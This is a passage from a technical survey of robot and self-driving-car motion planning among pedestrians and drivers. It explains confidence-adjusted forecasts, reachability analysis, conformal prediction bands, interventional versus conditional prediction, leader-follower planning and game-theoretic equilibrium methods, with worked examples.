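A planner can detect many such errors by comparing its forecasts with what people then do. Fisac and colleagues do this with the adjustable number in their drone's model of a walking person, which they call β. The model gives each step that the person might take this probability:

P(u | x; β) ∝ exp(β · Q(x, u))

Here x is where she is, u is a possible next step, and Q scores how well that step serves the goal the model assigns to her. For the drone, Q is higher when taking that step and then going straight to her goal would make her total walk shorter. The model gives every step the same probability when β is zero, and gives the most direct step a probability close to one when β is large.

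Fisac and colleagues' planner keeps a probability for each of about ten possible values of β and updates these probabilities after every step it observes. It multiplies the probability of each value by the probability of the person's step under that value, then rescales the results to add up to one. Its forecast is an average of the predictions from all the values, weighted by these probabilities. A surprising step shifts weight to low values of β, which widens the forecast.

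An invented example shows how quickly this works. Suppose β is equally likely to be 10 or 0.05, and a person can take either a direct step or one that adds 0.3 m to her walk. The probability that she takes the longer step is about 5% if β is 10 and almost 50% if β is 0.05. If she takes it, the probability that β is 0.05 rises from 50% to 91%. She then has to take four direct steps before 10 is again the more probable value. The planner's confidence falls faster than it recovers, which is safer than the reverse.

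The planner also has to give older observations less weight, since a model that fitted somebody a minute ago may not fit her now. Fisac and colleagues let the probabilities move back towards being equal between observations. The method in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* mixes a small share of the starting probabilities back in at every step. Its designers choose the lowest value of β based on how wide a range of movements they want to guard against when the model fits badly.

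Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then simulated a drone flying near replays of the walks, with one person in each simulation. They compared the updating planner with planners that fixed β at 0.05 or at 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the model included, the three planners did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that the model left out, the updating planner almost always kept a safe distance. It stayed further from people than the other two and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for a goal that the model did not include, all three kept similar distances, but the updating planner was several seconds faster.

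The method can detect that the model fits badly, but it can't identify the reason. A person who swerves around a spill and a person who swerves to let the robot through both leave the most direct path. In both cases β falls, the forecast widens and the planner becomes more cautious. In a crowd, this could make a robot hesitate just as people are making room for it. The replays could not reveal this problem, because the recorded people were not reacting to a drone.

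The 1% limit on collisions also doesn't cap a path's total risk, because the planner saves computing time by using the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. A path with a risk of 0.9% at each of five moments passes, although its total risk could be as high as 4.5%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on replanning to catch a growing risk before the drone reaches it.

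### Allowing for everything a person could do

A designer who trusts no forecast can make the robot avoid everywhere a person could physically reach. In the corridor with two people, this stops the robot almost at once. If each person can move sideways at 1 m/s, the gap certain to stay free after t seconds is 1.5 − 2t metres wide. It is too narrow for the robot after 0.25 seconds and gone after 0.75 seconds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call it overly conservative to plan against every permissible movement.

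A less drastic version uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis to take into account what the robot can do in response. This method calculates a number for every combination of the robot's position, speed and heading and the obstacles' positions and movements. Under the assumed models of how everything moves, the number is positive if the robot can still avoid a collision and negative if it no longer can. A fast robot a metre from a wall can already have a negative number. The planner that counted on future observations lacked this check on whether the robot would still be able to act on them.

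The calculation takes too long to repeat for every new scene, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* trains neural networks in advance on cases that a slower program has solved. In its main designs, a network learns only how much to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the amount can never be negative. A spot inside a known obstacle is therefore never rated safe, however wrong the network is. But if the network subtracts too little, a robot near an obstacle can be rated safe when it is already going too fast to avoid it. In the simulations and hardware tests, the method avoided collisions better than planners based on distance alone, especially when the planner looked only a short way ahead or the obstacles moved.

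Worst-case planning doesn't need people to help the robot, but its guarantee depends on how designers assume people can move. If people may run in any direction at any moment, no robot slower than they are can guarantee to keep away from them. Designers can let the robot move by ruling out some human movements, but the guarantee then holds only as long as nobody makes those movements.

### Error bands from past walks

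Designers can also set the margin from the forecaster's past errors, a method called conformal prediction. It works with any forecaster and does not require errors to follow a bell curve. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses it in a receding-horizon planner.

Suppose that a team has recorded 99 walks that the forecaster did not learn from. They run the forecaster on each walk, note its largest error in metres, and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. They then take the 95th as the radius of a band around every new forecast and keep the robot out of that band. A new walk will stay inside its band with a probability of 95%. The reason is symmetry. If the new walk comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has 95 chances in 100 of being no larger than the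 95th. In general, for n recorded walks:

P(new error ≤ k-th smallest recorded error) = k / (n + 1)

Conformal prediction makes a forecaster's stated confidence match its record, but not its forecasts more accurate. In the corridor with two people, 95% of sideways errors are smaller than 0.59 m, so a conformal band would be almost exactly as wide as the two-deviation band that stopped the robot. It would show that the figure of 0.05 m is far too small for the forecast, and the robot would still freeze.

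The bands can also be wider than necessary. The 2022 planner calculates a separate band for each future time step and divides the permitted failure rate among them. With 12 steps and a total allowance of 5%, each step gets about 0.4%, and the paper names this as a possible source of excess caution. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the division by using each walk's largest error, but their band is then as wide half a second ahead as it is five seconds ahead.

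The symmetry argument fails if new walks differ from the recorded ones, as they might if the team recorded on quiet evenings and the robot works at lunchtime. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar situations. Other planners adjust the bands as the robot works. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, object that the guarantee then holds only as a long-run average, so the robot would need a long warm-up among real people before it reached the promised level of safety.

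### When the plan changes the errors

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) shows that a planner's caution alone can make the robot's records of people's behavior out of date. When the planner widens its margins, the robot moves differently and people respond to the change. For instance, pedestrians might start to cut in front of a robot that hangs back, but its margins were based on how they behaved before. Binny's planner recalculates its margins repeatedly to follow such changes. In simulations with two and three agents, it raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

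Huang and colleagues do the recalculation before the robot moves. Their planner first makes a plan as if the forecast were perfect. It then simulates people reacting to that plan many times, uses the forecaster's errors in those simulations to set the bands, and plans again. It repeats this until the plan and the bands settle or it reaches a round limit. A penalty on large changes keeps the plan from swinging back and forth.

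The resulting guarantee applies to the simulated people. Huang and colleagues model them with ORCA, a collision-avoidance program in which each party does half the work of avoiding the other. Real people who do less than half would produce different prediction errors. Although the planner is meant to stay safe without relying on cooperation, it sets its safety margins by observing simulated people who cooperate.

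Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' planner starts with a wide margin and revises it after each round of driving. Suppose it starts with a radius of 2 m, and the errors recorded in the first round require only 0.8 m. The planner cannot switch straight to 0.8 m, because a plan with a smaller margin might change how people walk. The researchers therefore assume that a given change in the robot's controls shifts people's paths by no more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.2 m for the new plan, the planner adds it to the 0.8 m and uses a radius of 1.0 m in the next round.

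They prove that every round is safe at the chosen probability if the limit is correct, and demonstrate the method in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a drone. But someone has to supply the limit, and people do not always react gradually. A pedestrian at the kerb either crosses or waits, so a slightly faster car can change her decision and move her path by several metres. A limit large enough to cover that change would keep the radius wide.

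Both methods therefore reintroduce some model of people's reactions, but they need less from it than a planner that forecasts reactions directly. Huang and colleagues use the simulated reactions only to set the width of the bands. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues need only an upper limit on how far people's paths might shift, not the direction of the shift.

### Turning away early

Wide margins matter less if the robot avoids tight spots. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues' planner, Frozone, turns the robot away from the zone where it predicts that people will converge. It chooses the smaller of two turns. The first just takes the robot out of the zone. The second points the robot at the nearest person's current position, so that it passes behind her as she walks on. If she stops instead, the robot is heading for her, and the next round of planning has to correct that.

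The drop of more than 80% in freezing comes from simulations with a single pedestrian, which the researchers chose because freezing is easier to measure there. When the pedestrian started 3 m away, walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it, the three other planners froze every time and Frozone never did. When the pedestrian started 4 m away, the other planners froze in 81% to 100% of runs, and Frozone again never froze. Results in crowds were more modest. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for the best of the other planners. Among five people walking at random, Frozone also succeeded in 60% of attempts, but one of the other planners succeeded in 70%. When more than one person per square metre is in view, Frozone switches to a learned collision-avoidance program.

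*Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes the Probabilistic Gap Planner, which looks further ahead. It extends everyone's present speed and direction over eight seconds and tries about twenty paths that fan out from the robot and bend back towards its goal. For each quarter of a second on a path, it multiplies the robot's progress by the probability that the robot has got that far without a collision. A crowded stretch therefore lowers the value of everything beyond it but does not rule the path out, so the planner always has a best path. It passes the first direction of that path to an ordinary short-range planner, which handles collision avoidance.

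Probst and colleagues ran more than 6,600 simulations in a space 10 m square with up to 100 people. They first added the gap planner to a short-range planner that, like RHINO's, picks the best speed and turn from those that avoid a collision. The average trip fell from 15.5 to 14.5 seconds, and the collision rate barely changed. When they added the gap planner to a short-range planner that treats people as pushing the robot away, collisions fell from 1.34% to 0.89% of the time steps in which the robot was moving, but trips took slightly longer. The gap planner also ran ten times a second on a real robot in an office corridor, but they report no measurements from that test.

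The gap planner does assume some cooperation. Its forecasts ignore people's reactions, but it then reduces each predicted collision risk because people generally try to avoid collisions. The reduction grows with the uncertainty of the forecast. When both parties move at walking pace, it cuts the risk to a ninth for predictions about five and a half seconds ahead or more. The planner applies the same reduction whether a person has seen the robot or is looking at a phone. A wrong reduction mostly leads the robot to choose a poor direction, because the short-range planner still has to steer it past anyone in the way. The robot can still freeze if the gap is too narrow and the short-range planner does not allow for people making way.

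## The case for predicting how people will react to the plan

Some gaps in traffic open only when a vehicle moves towards them. On a busy street, the cars in the lane a driver wants to join may be less than a car's length apart. Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, simulated merges with cars 4.8 m long and average gaps as short as 2.4 m. A planner that waits for a large enough gap may wait indefinitely, because other drivers have no reason to make room for a car that isn't trying to merge. Human drivers edge towards the lane until somebody gives way.

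Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) apply Trautman and Krause's diagnosis to traffic like this in *INTERACT*, a paper on planning for self-driving cars. In their view, the planner needs one forecast of the surrounding traffic if the car waits and another if it edges over.

### Forecasts that take the plan as an input

Conditional prediction is one way to get such forecasts. It predicts people's paths given that the robot is observed to follow a certain future path. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to do this using recordings totaling 18 years of continuous driving. For each training example, they picked one vehicle at random. In 95% of cases they gave the network that vehicle's actual future path, along with everyone's recent movements, and the network learned to predict where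 the surrounding vehicles went over the next 15 seconds. After training, a planner can replace the recorded path with its own candidate path.

The extra input cut the average error by 10%. This average covers the network's six most probable paths for each vehicle, weighted by their probabilities. The error of the best of the six fell by only 3%, so the input mainly helped the network choose between paths it already predicted. In one recorded turn, for example, the network gave a car a high probability of crossing the junction when it lacked the input, but predicted that the car would yield to the other vehicle when it had it.

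The approach has also helped a robot move among pedestrians. *Risk-Sensitive Sequential Action Control with Multi-Modal Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2020) describes an indoor experiment with a real robot and five people. With forecasts that didn't account for its plan, the robot was too conservative at one risk setting and unsafe at the other. With forecasts conditioned on its plan, the experimenters saw no collisions at either setting.

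### The robot as leader

A planner can also work out people's reactions from what they are trying to achieve. Sadigh and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars in 2016, and *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) explains the method. The planner has a reward function for the human driver, r_H, which scores outcomes from her point of view, and another for the robot, r_R. For each candidate robot plan u_R, it calculates the driver's best response:

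u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that makes r_H(u_R, u_H) largest

It then picks the plan that is best for the robot, given that response:

u_R* = the u_R that makes r_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)) largest

The robot carries out the first action, observes what the driver does, and plans again. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. In equilibrium methods, by contrast, each party's plan must be a best response to the other's.

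This calculation produces some familiar driving manners that nobody programmed. The robot car sometimes merges in front of another car because the planner predicts that the driver will slow down. Samavi and colleagues mention a robot car that backs up at an intersection to signal that the human driver should go first. They note that this work usually involves one robot and one driver on a road with clear rules.

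Predicting only a driver's single best response does not account for the driver doing something else. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) instead uses a learned model that gives probabilities for several responses. In its tests, a robot car and a car controlled by a person had to weave across each other's path. In one of the robot's candidate plans, it would accelerate hard, and the model predicted that the person would probably slow down to let it pass. People did not always cooperate, and in one run both cars accelerated and the person persisted, cutting the robot off.

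### Putting pedestrians' choices inside the robot's plan

SICNav, Samavi and colleagues' planner, applies the leader-follower idea to several pedestrians at once. It assumes that each person follows ORCA, the collision-avoidance program in which each party makes half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. At each time step, a modelled person has a preferred velocity towards her goal. ORCA rules out velocities that would lead to a collision within a couple of seconds, given everyone's current positions and speeds, and she takes the permitted velocity closest to her preferred one. If no velocity is permitted, the planner loosens the limits as little as possible.

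The robot has to reach its goal while keeping a minimum distance from everyone, and its planner treats each person's ORCA problem as a constraint. This nests smaller optimisation problems inside the robot's own, which makes it hard to solve directly. Samavi and colleagues therefore replace each inner problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold only at the problem's best solution. A standard solver can then adjust the robot's path and people's predicted reactions together.

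Samavi and colleagues tested SICNav in a simulated corridor where the robot and the people all had to pass through a doorway 1 m wide. With three simulated people who followed ORCA, the robot took 4.4 seconds on average and stood still in 1% of time steps. The same planner with constant-velocity forecasts took 7.1 seconds and stood still in 5%. This comparison favours SICNav because its planner uses the same model that the simulated people followed. When the people followed a different model, SICNav was still faster, at 4.8 seconds against 6.3 with constant-velocity forecasts.

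Both kinds of simulated people make way, though, and the choice between them can greatly affect a planner's results. A planner like RHINO's, which does not model people's reactions, stood still in 55% of time steps among the first kind and 10% among the second.

The researchers also ran a real robot 80 times in a room with one to three people, again comparing SICNav with a planner that uses constant-velocity forecasts. The SICNav robot strayed less from the shortest path, averaging 0.13 m against 0.30 m with two people and 0.17 m against 0.27 m with three. Safety results were mixed. With three people, the SICNav robot spent less time too close to somebody (0.36 seconds per run against 0.77), but with two it spent slightly more (0.38 against 0.26).

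A robot that predicts how people will react to it does not have to push in front of them. SICNav, which predicts these reactions, often made the robot slow down and let people cross first, while the constant-velocity planner made it swerve.

In another run, two people deliberately walked straight at the robot, although the forecast had them going round it. The robot backed away safely because it replanned ten times a second and only had to avoid them for one step at a time. That works for a 20 kg robot with free floor behind it, but a car at speed cannot back away. The method also slows down in crowds, because the size of the problem grows with the square of the number of people. Samavi and colleagues showed it running in real time with up to three people.

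### When yielding comes first

Trautman warned that planners that assume everyone gives way can make robots obnoxious and dangerous. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows how a forecaster can learn that assumption from accurate records of careful drivers, even if the robot's designers never made it. These drivers tend to pull out when somebody is already yielding, so pulling out and yielding go together in the records.

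Suppose a researcher has recorded 100 encounters in which one driver wants to merge ahead of another. At the start of each recording, nothing shows what the other driver will do. Over the next second, she begins to yield in 40 of them. The merging driver watches for this, and he enters in 38 of those 40 encounters and in only 2 of the other 60.

| | Merging driver enters | Merging driver waits | Total |
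|---|---|---|---|
| Other driver yields | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Other driver does not yield | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A conditional forecast for entering uses only the first column. The merging driver entered 40 times and the other driver yielded in 38 of those cases, so the probability of yielding given entry is 95%. When the merging driver waited, the other driver yielded in 2 of 60 cases, or about 3%. A planner that compares these two forecasts will treat entering as a way to make people yield, but in the recordings the other driver yielded first, which led the merging driver to enter.

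Now suppose a robot decides at the start to enter no matter what the other driver does. It will meet all 100 drivers, including the 60 that a careful driver would mostly have waited for. If its entry doesn't change what they do, only 40% will yield and 60% will keep going, which is 12 times the 5% in the planner's forecast.

The 40% is an interventional prediction, a forecast of the paths people will take if the robot is made to follow a certain path that they learn of only as it happens. Tang and colleagues take the idea from the theory of causality, which distinguishes seeing from doing. Seeing the robot follow f_R gives the forecast p(f | z, f_R), while making it follow f_R gives p(f | z, do(f_R)), where "do" means that the robot follows f_R regardless of how the other driver behaves.

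### Two cars and a crossing point

Tang and colleagues compared the two forecasts in a simulation of two cars whose paths cross. Both cars start 15 m from the crossing point, the human-driven one at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. The simulated human follows a standard model of driving with some random variation. At every moment, the car that would reach the crossing point sooner at its current speed has priority. At first this is the human-driven car, which would take 1.9 seconds to the robot's 3 seconds. But the robot accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

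If the human-driven car held its speed, priority would pass to the robot after 0.75 seconds, when the human-driven car would be 9 m from the crossing point. To stop in that distance, it would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s², more than twice the comfortable rate in the driving model.

The conditional forecast assumes that the same driving model controls both cars. Under that model, the slower car normally gives way, so hard acceleration is a sign that the other car is already yielding. In the forecast, the human-driven car therefore yields every time and the cars never collide. Tang and colleagues then simulated what happens when the robot accelerates whether or not the other car is yielding. The human-driven car did not always yield, and when it did, it started braking much later than forecast. Some runs ended in a collision.

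The conditional forecast treats the human driver as if she already knew the robot's plan. Leader-follower planners make the same assumption explicitly by calculating a driver's best response to a plan she hasn't seen. The error is smaller when the plan covers only a moment or two, since she can soon see most of it.

### Catching forecasts that react too early

The premature braking suggests a test. If people learn of the robot's path only as it happens, their movement in the first two seconds cannot depend on what the robot does later. Tang and colleagues used this to check Trajectron++, the forecasting network from the experiment with five people, on recordings of city driving. They split the robot's six-second path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of people's movement in the first two seconds.

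For this, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The value of one part of the path is the improvement it brings, averaged over every combination of the other parts the network might receive. To withhold a part, they replaced it with a guess from a second forecaster.

Using the first two seconds of the robot's path in the forecast reduced the average error by about 1.5 cm. Each of the later parts reduced it by about 0.5 cm, when they should have had no effect. The researchers traced the fault to a connection that fed the robot's whole future path into every step of the forecast. When they removed that connection, the later parts no longer reduced the error.

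Half a centimetre is tiny, but it is an average that includes many scenes in which nobody interacts. Tang and colleagues expect the error to matter in the few scenes with strong interaction, but they acknowledge that recordings cannot show how dangerous it would be in those scenes.

The usual accuracy scores would not have exposed the fault. One score measures how much probability a forecast gives to the path a person actually took. On that score, the original network did 13.4% better than a version given no information about the robot's future, and the repaired network did only 4.8% better. The original and repaired networks had nearly equal distance errors, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy might well pick the faulty one.

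Conditional forecasts score better on recorded data because every recorded driver was reacting to others. On the 40 recorded entries in the merging example, a forecast of 95% looks much more accurate than one of 40%, although 40% is the right figure for a robot that enters regardless. Tang and colleagues therefore propose comparing accuracy only among models that have passed the timing test.

This bias makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. The 10% gain that Tolstaya and colleagues measured may come partly from hindsight. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that conditional forecasts brought a planner's choices closer to those of recorded human drivers, but those drivers had chosen their paths while watching everyone around them.

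### What records cannot supply

The repair is to build the forecast one step at a time, so that each step depends only on what has already happened:

p(f | z, do(f_R)) = ∏ p(f_t | z, f_1, …, f_(t−1), f_R,1, …, f_R,(t−1))

Here f_t is where people are at step t, f_R,t is where the robot is, and the product ∏ runs over all the steps. In the merging example, a forecaster built this way cannot use an entry during second 3 as evidence of yielding during second 2.

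Some planners already work like this. Distelzweig and colleagues use a network that predicts everyone's next move together, and at each step they replace the robot's predicted move with the planned one. This is an intervention, although they describe their forecasts as conditioned on the plan. In SICNav, the modelled people respond only to the robot's current position and velocity.

A model can get the order of events right and still infer a false cause. In an example from Tolstaya and colleagues, two cars side by side slow down because a traffic light has changed, and their model cannot tell this from one car slowing in response to the other. A forecaster that works step by step could make the same mistake if one car brakes slightly earlier, and it would still pass the timing test. It could also infer the wrong cause when a driver waves somebody in and the recording doesn't show the wave.

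Records also contain few examples of the moves a robot most needs to know about. Some of the 60 drivers who did not yield would probably have braked if a car had started to come across. If half of them had, 70 drivers in 100 would yield to a robot that enters without waiting for them to yield first. The recordings don't show the true figure, because they include only two entries in front of a driver who wasn't already yielding, and the merging driver may have picked those two for their unusually large gaps. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that claims about actions nobody took need explicit assumptions, backed where possible by evidence such as controlled experiments.

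Planning makes such gaps in the data more dangerous. A planner searches for the path with the best predicted outcome, so it can choose an unfamiliar path because the forecast for that path is wrong. Tang and colleagues suggest adding a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, and Tolstaya and colleagues suggest first checking how probable the plan is. However, these checks can also reject the assertive moves for which a forecast of reactions would be most useful.

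### Where driving methods stand in 2026

Distelzweig and colleagues measured both the benefit and the danger on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving, in a mode where the simulated traffic reacts to the planner's car. They report that the best planners on nuPlan that reason about other traffic had until then relied on forecasts that assume constant velocity, and that planners using learned models of how traffic reacts had not driven better.

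The INTERACT planner starts from five rough paths, each representing a different intention, such as changing lanes early or staying put. It forecasts how traffic would react to each path, then refines the path using that forecast. Running a new forecast for every small refinement would take too long, so the planner assumes that other drivers respond to the car's general intention. A penalty keeps each refined path close to the rough one.

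In 30 lane-change scenarios, INTERACT scored 89.1. The score fell to 84.7 when the researchers left the car's plan out of the learned forecasts, and to 85.3 when they used constant-velocity forecasts instead. In this test, learned forecasts were no better than constant-velocity ones unless they included reactions to the car's plan. On a broader set of hard scenarios, leaving out the plan made almost no difference. Predicting reactions seems to matter much more in some situations than in others, although 30 scenarios is a small test.

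The researchers also removed the penalty for straying from the rough path. The car's progress score then rose by 4.0 points on the hard scenarios, but its score for keeping a safe time margin fell by 6.3 points on those scenarios and by 6.7 in the lane changes. The planner had found paths that looked good only because the forecast no longer applied to them.

A program can also drive well in such tests without explicitly forecasting reactions. TerraZero, a driving program that learned through self-play and makes no separate forecast, scored higher than INTERACT on two of the three test sets for which both have results, and lower on the third.

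### Keeping a way out

A planner can use the chance that somebody will yield to decide what to try, without relying on it for safety. Isele's merging car keeps an estimate for each driver of how likely she is to let it in. Every estimate starts at 50%, and the planner updates it after each observation:

new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × observation

The observation is 1 if the driver is yielding and 0 if she isn't, and a higher α makes the estimate change more slowly. If α is 0.8, an estimate of 50% rises to 60% after one observation of yielding and falls to 40% after one of not yielding.

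The planner uses these estimates to choose a gap. It then rejects any move that would end in a collision if the driver behind the gap did not brake, even when she probably would. The car can edge towards the gap only while it can still slow down and return to its own lane. In the merging example, a robot that commits to entering meets a driver who keeps going in up to 60% of encounters. A robot that edges over can find out which drivers will yield before it commits. Its attempts also provide examples of approaches to drivers who had not already begun to yield, which the recordings lack.

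This protects only against responses the planner accounts for, as Isele acknowledges. His simulated drivers include some who speed up to close the gap, and some who start to do this and then change their minds. A planner that accounted only for drivers braking or carrying on would not have an exit ready for these cases.

### When the forecast is right and the conduct is bad

Better forecasts of how people react can also help a robot take advantage of them. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot crosses a hall of 300 people, each either shy or curious. Shy people usually move away when the robot comes near, and curious people usually come closer. The robot cannot see who is shy and who is curious, so its planner works this out from how people move. The robot can also yell, which makes everyone nearby back away quickly.

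When everybody was shy, the planner learned this, and the robot "dashes towards the goal", in the paper's words, even with people in the way. It crossed in 77 steps on average and never bumped into anyone. When everybody was curious, it needed 124 steps and yelled about 12 times per crossing.

The simulated people behaved as the planner's model predicted, so the dash isn't intrusion in the strict sense, which requires a wrong forecast. A person who has to hurry out of the way may still find it just as intrusive.

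The planner's scoring explains this behavior. The robot earns 1,000 points for crossing the hall and loses 200 for bumping into someone, 25 for yelling and 1 for each step. Ignoring any time saved, yelling raises the expected score whenever it lowers the chance of a bump by more than 12.5 percentage points. The robot loses no points for driving at shy people until they move, except the 1 point per step. A penalty for making people move would change that, but a more accurate forecast would not.

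*Planning Coordinated Human-Robot Motions with Neural Network Full-Body Prediction Models* (2022) shows that such weights can shift the burden to the person: giving the robot's own costs more weight made the planned path shorter for the robot and longer for the person. That shift was a side effect, but a designer can also make it the goal. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated self-driving car that first tests how fast a driver wants to go. If she wants to go fast, the car slows down in front of her until she changes lanes.

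A robot's influence over people may not last. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) examines a car with a leader-follower planner that is rewarded for avoiding collisions and for slowing human drivers down. The planner treats every encounter as a new game with the same kind of driver, but real drivers adapt, and manoeuvres that used to influence them stop working. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) includes a simulated driver who expects the car to repeat its average behaviour from their last three encounters. If the car has cut in each time, she can prepare for it and may close the gap, but a planner with a fixed model of her would still predict that she will brake.

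## The case for treating movement as a joint decision

When two pedestrians meet in a corridor, they watch each other and both adjust, and each adjustment changes what the other should do next. A leader-follower planner doesn't capture this because it assumes the robot chooses first and people respond. On the joint view, the planner should look for a combination of paths that everyone, including the robot, would accept given what the others are doing.

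Sun and colleagues make this case with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They prefer it to leader-follower models because people in a crowd have equal status and decide at the same time. They also prefer it to models like interacting Gaussian processes, which in their view treat the robot and the crowd as one team with a shared aim. A pedestrian has her own destination and gives way because a collision would be bad for her too, so cooperation should follow from everyone's separate interests.

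### Two walkers and two sides

Suppose Ada and Ben walk towards each other in a corridor with windows along one wall and doors along the other. Each must pick the window side or the door side. If they pick opposite sides, they pass freely. If they pick the same side, they block each other and have to stop, and each receives a penalty of 1.

| | Ben takes the window side | Ben takes the door side |
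|---|---|---|
| Ada takes the window side | Each loses 1 | Nobody loses |
| Ada takes the door side | Nobody loses | Each loses 1 |

A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "window side". A mixed strategy gives each choice a probability, such as 70% window and 30% door. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

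This game has two equilibria in pure strategies: Ada by the windows with Ben by the doors, and the reverse. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each picks a side at random, with equal probability, and they clash half the time. Neither has a reason to change, because each faces a 50% chance of a clash on either side.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless build their planner on mixed strategies, which keep several possible paths open for each person. They consider a pure equilibrium too assertive because it assigns each person one exact path when human behaviour is so uncertain.

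### Reweighting paths until they settle

The Bayesian Recursive Nash Equilibrium (BRNE) method starts with what each agent would do if nobody else were there. For each person, the planner samples many paths scattered around the one she would take if she kept her current speed and direction. For the robot, a simpler planner supplies a route to the goal, and BRNE samples paths around it. These samples represent each agent's preferred distribution, p′.

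The planner then takes one agent at a time. For each of that agent's sampled paths s, it calculates R(s), the expected risk of colliding with the others given how probable their paths currently are. It uses this risk to reweight the path:

p(s) ∝ p′(s) · exp(−R(s))

A path with an expected risk of 0.1 keeps 90% of its original weight before rescaling, and one with a risk of 2 keeps 14%. The planner then reweights the next agent's paths, using the weights it has just calculated for the first. After it has reweighted everyone's paths, it repeats the process, starting again from each agent's preferred distribution but using the other agents' latest weights. In tests with up to eight agents, the weights settled within ten rounds. The robot then briefly follows the weighted average of its own paths, observes everyone again and replans.

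Each agent i in this game tries to minimise

J_i = E[R_i] + D(p_i ‖ p_i′)

The first term is the agent's expected collision risk. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution and its preferred one, which measures how far the agent has departed from its preferences. An agent may have to leave its preferred paths to avoid running into people, but avoiding all risk may require it to give up its route.

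Sun and colleagues prove that each reweighting minimizes the agent's J_i while the others stay fixed. It also lowers the total of every pair's collision risk and every agent's departure from its preferred paths. This total can't fall below zero, so it has to settle, and they show that it settles at a Nash equilibrium. By then, the expected collision risk has fallen by at least the sum of all the departures.

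They call the equilibrium global, meaning that each agent's distribution is at least as good as every alternative, including very different ones. But a game can have several such equilibria, and the proof doesn't show which one the people in front of the robot are following.

The method is fast because it solves only this one game. With four agents and 100 sampled paths for each, it took 11 milliseconds, compared with a published time of 509 milliseconds for ALGAMES, one of the fastest general-purpose solvers.

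### From simulated circles to a walking robot

In the first tests, BRNE chose paths for all the agents, so they all behaved as it assumed. They started on a circle 3 m in radius and crossed to the other side. The version fast enough for a robot had collisions in 2% of runs with four agents and 7% with eight. The proof guarantees only that risk won't rise, so collisions can still happen.

Sun and colleagues then let BRNE control only the robot, among five simulated people who followed ORCA, the program in which each party makes half the adjustment. The robot collided in 18% of 100 runs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning collided in 15%, and a robot that also followed ORCA never collided. The ORCA robot was slower, taking 10.1 seconds on average compared with 8.3 for BRNE, and it had the advantage of following the same rules as the simulated people. Even so, these figures don't fit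 Sun and colleagues' summary that BRNE consistently beats other methods on safety.

BRNE did much better on recordings of real pedestrians, which covered 33 episodes with an average of 44 people in each. The simpler planner that supplies the robot's preferred route hit people 37 times on its own. Adding BRNE reduced this to one collision, when a recorded person suddenly appeared in front of the robot, and made the average trip 1.3 seconds longer. A planner that treats people as pushing the robot away also had one collision and was three seconds faster than BRNE, but it failed to finish one episode.

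The recorded people could not react to the robot, so BRNE was wrong whenever it predicted that one of them would make room for it. Its good results show that a planner that assumes cooperation can still cope when people don't cooperate, if it replans quickly, but they don't show that the assumption helped.

A four-legged robot using BRNE crossed a 3 m wide space ten times among four to ten people without colliding or freezing. It replanned five times a second. The researchers had told people to "treat the robot as a walking person or dog", which may have produced some of the cooperation that BRNE assumes. They present these runs as a demonstration, without a comparison to other planners.

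### When both lean the same way

The corridor game is a harder test of the idea than a wide hall, because the two walkers have to coordinate. Here a robot running BRNE takes Ada's place, and each agent has only two paths, one by the windows and one by the doors. The collision risk is 4 if both take the same side and zero otherwise.

If neither the robot nor Ben prefers a side, each starts with a 50% chance of choosing either one. Both sides are equally risky, so the reweighting changes nothing and the probability of a clash stays at one half. The guaranteed fall in risk is zero because neither has departed from their preferred distribution. The robot also follows the weighted average of the two paths rather than picking one at random, and that average runs down the middle of the corridor, straight towards Ben.

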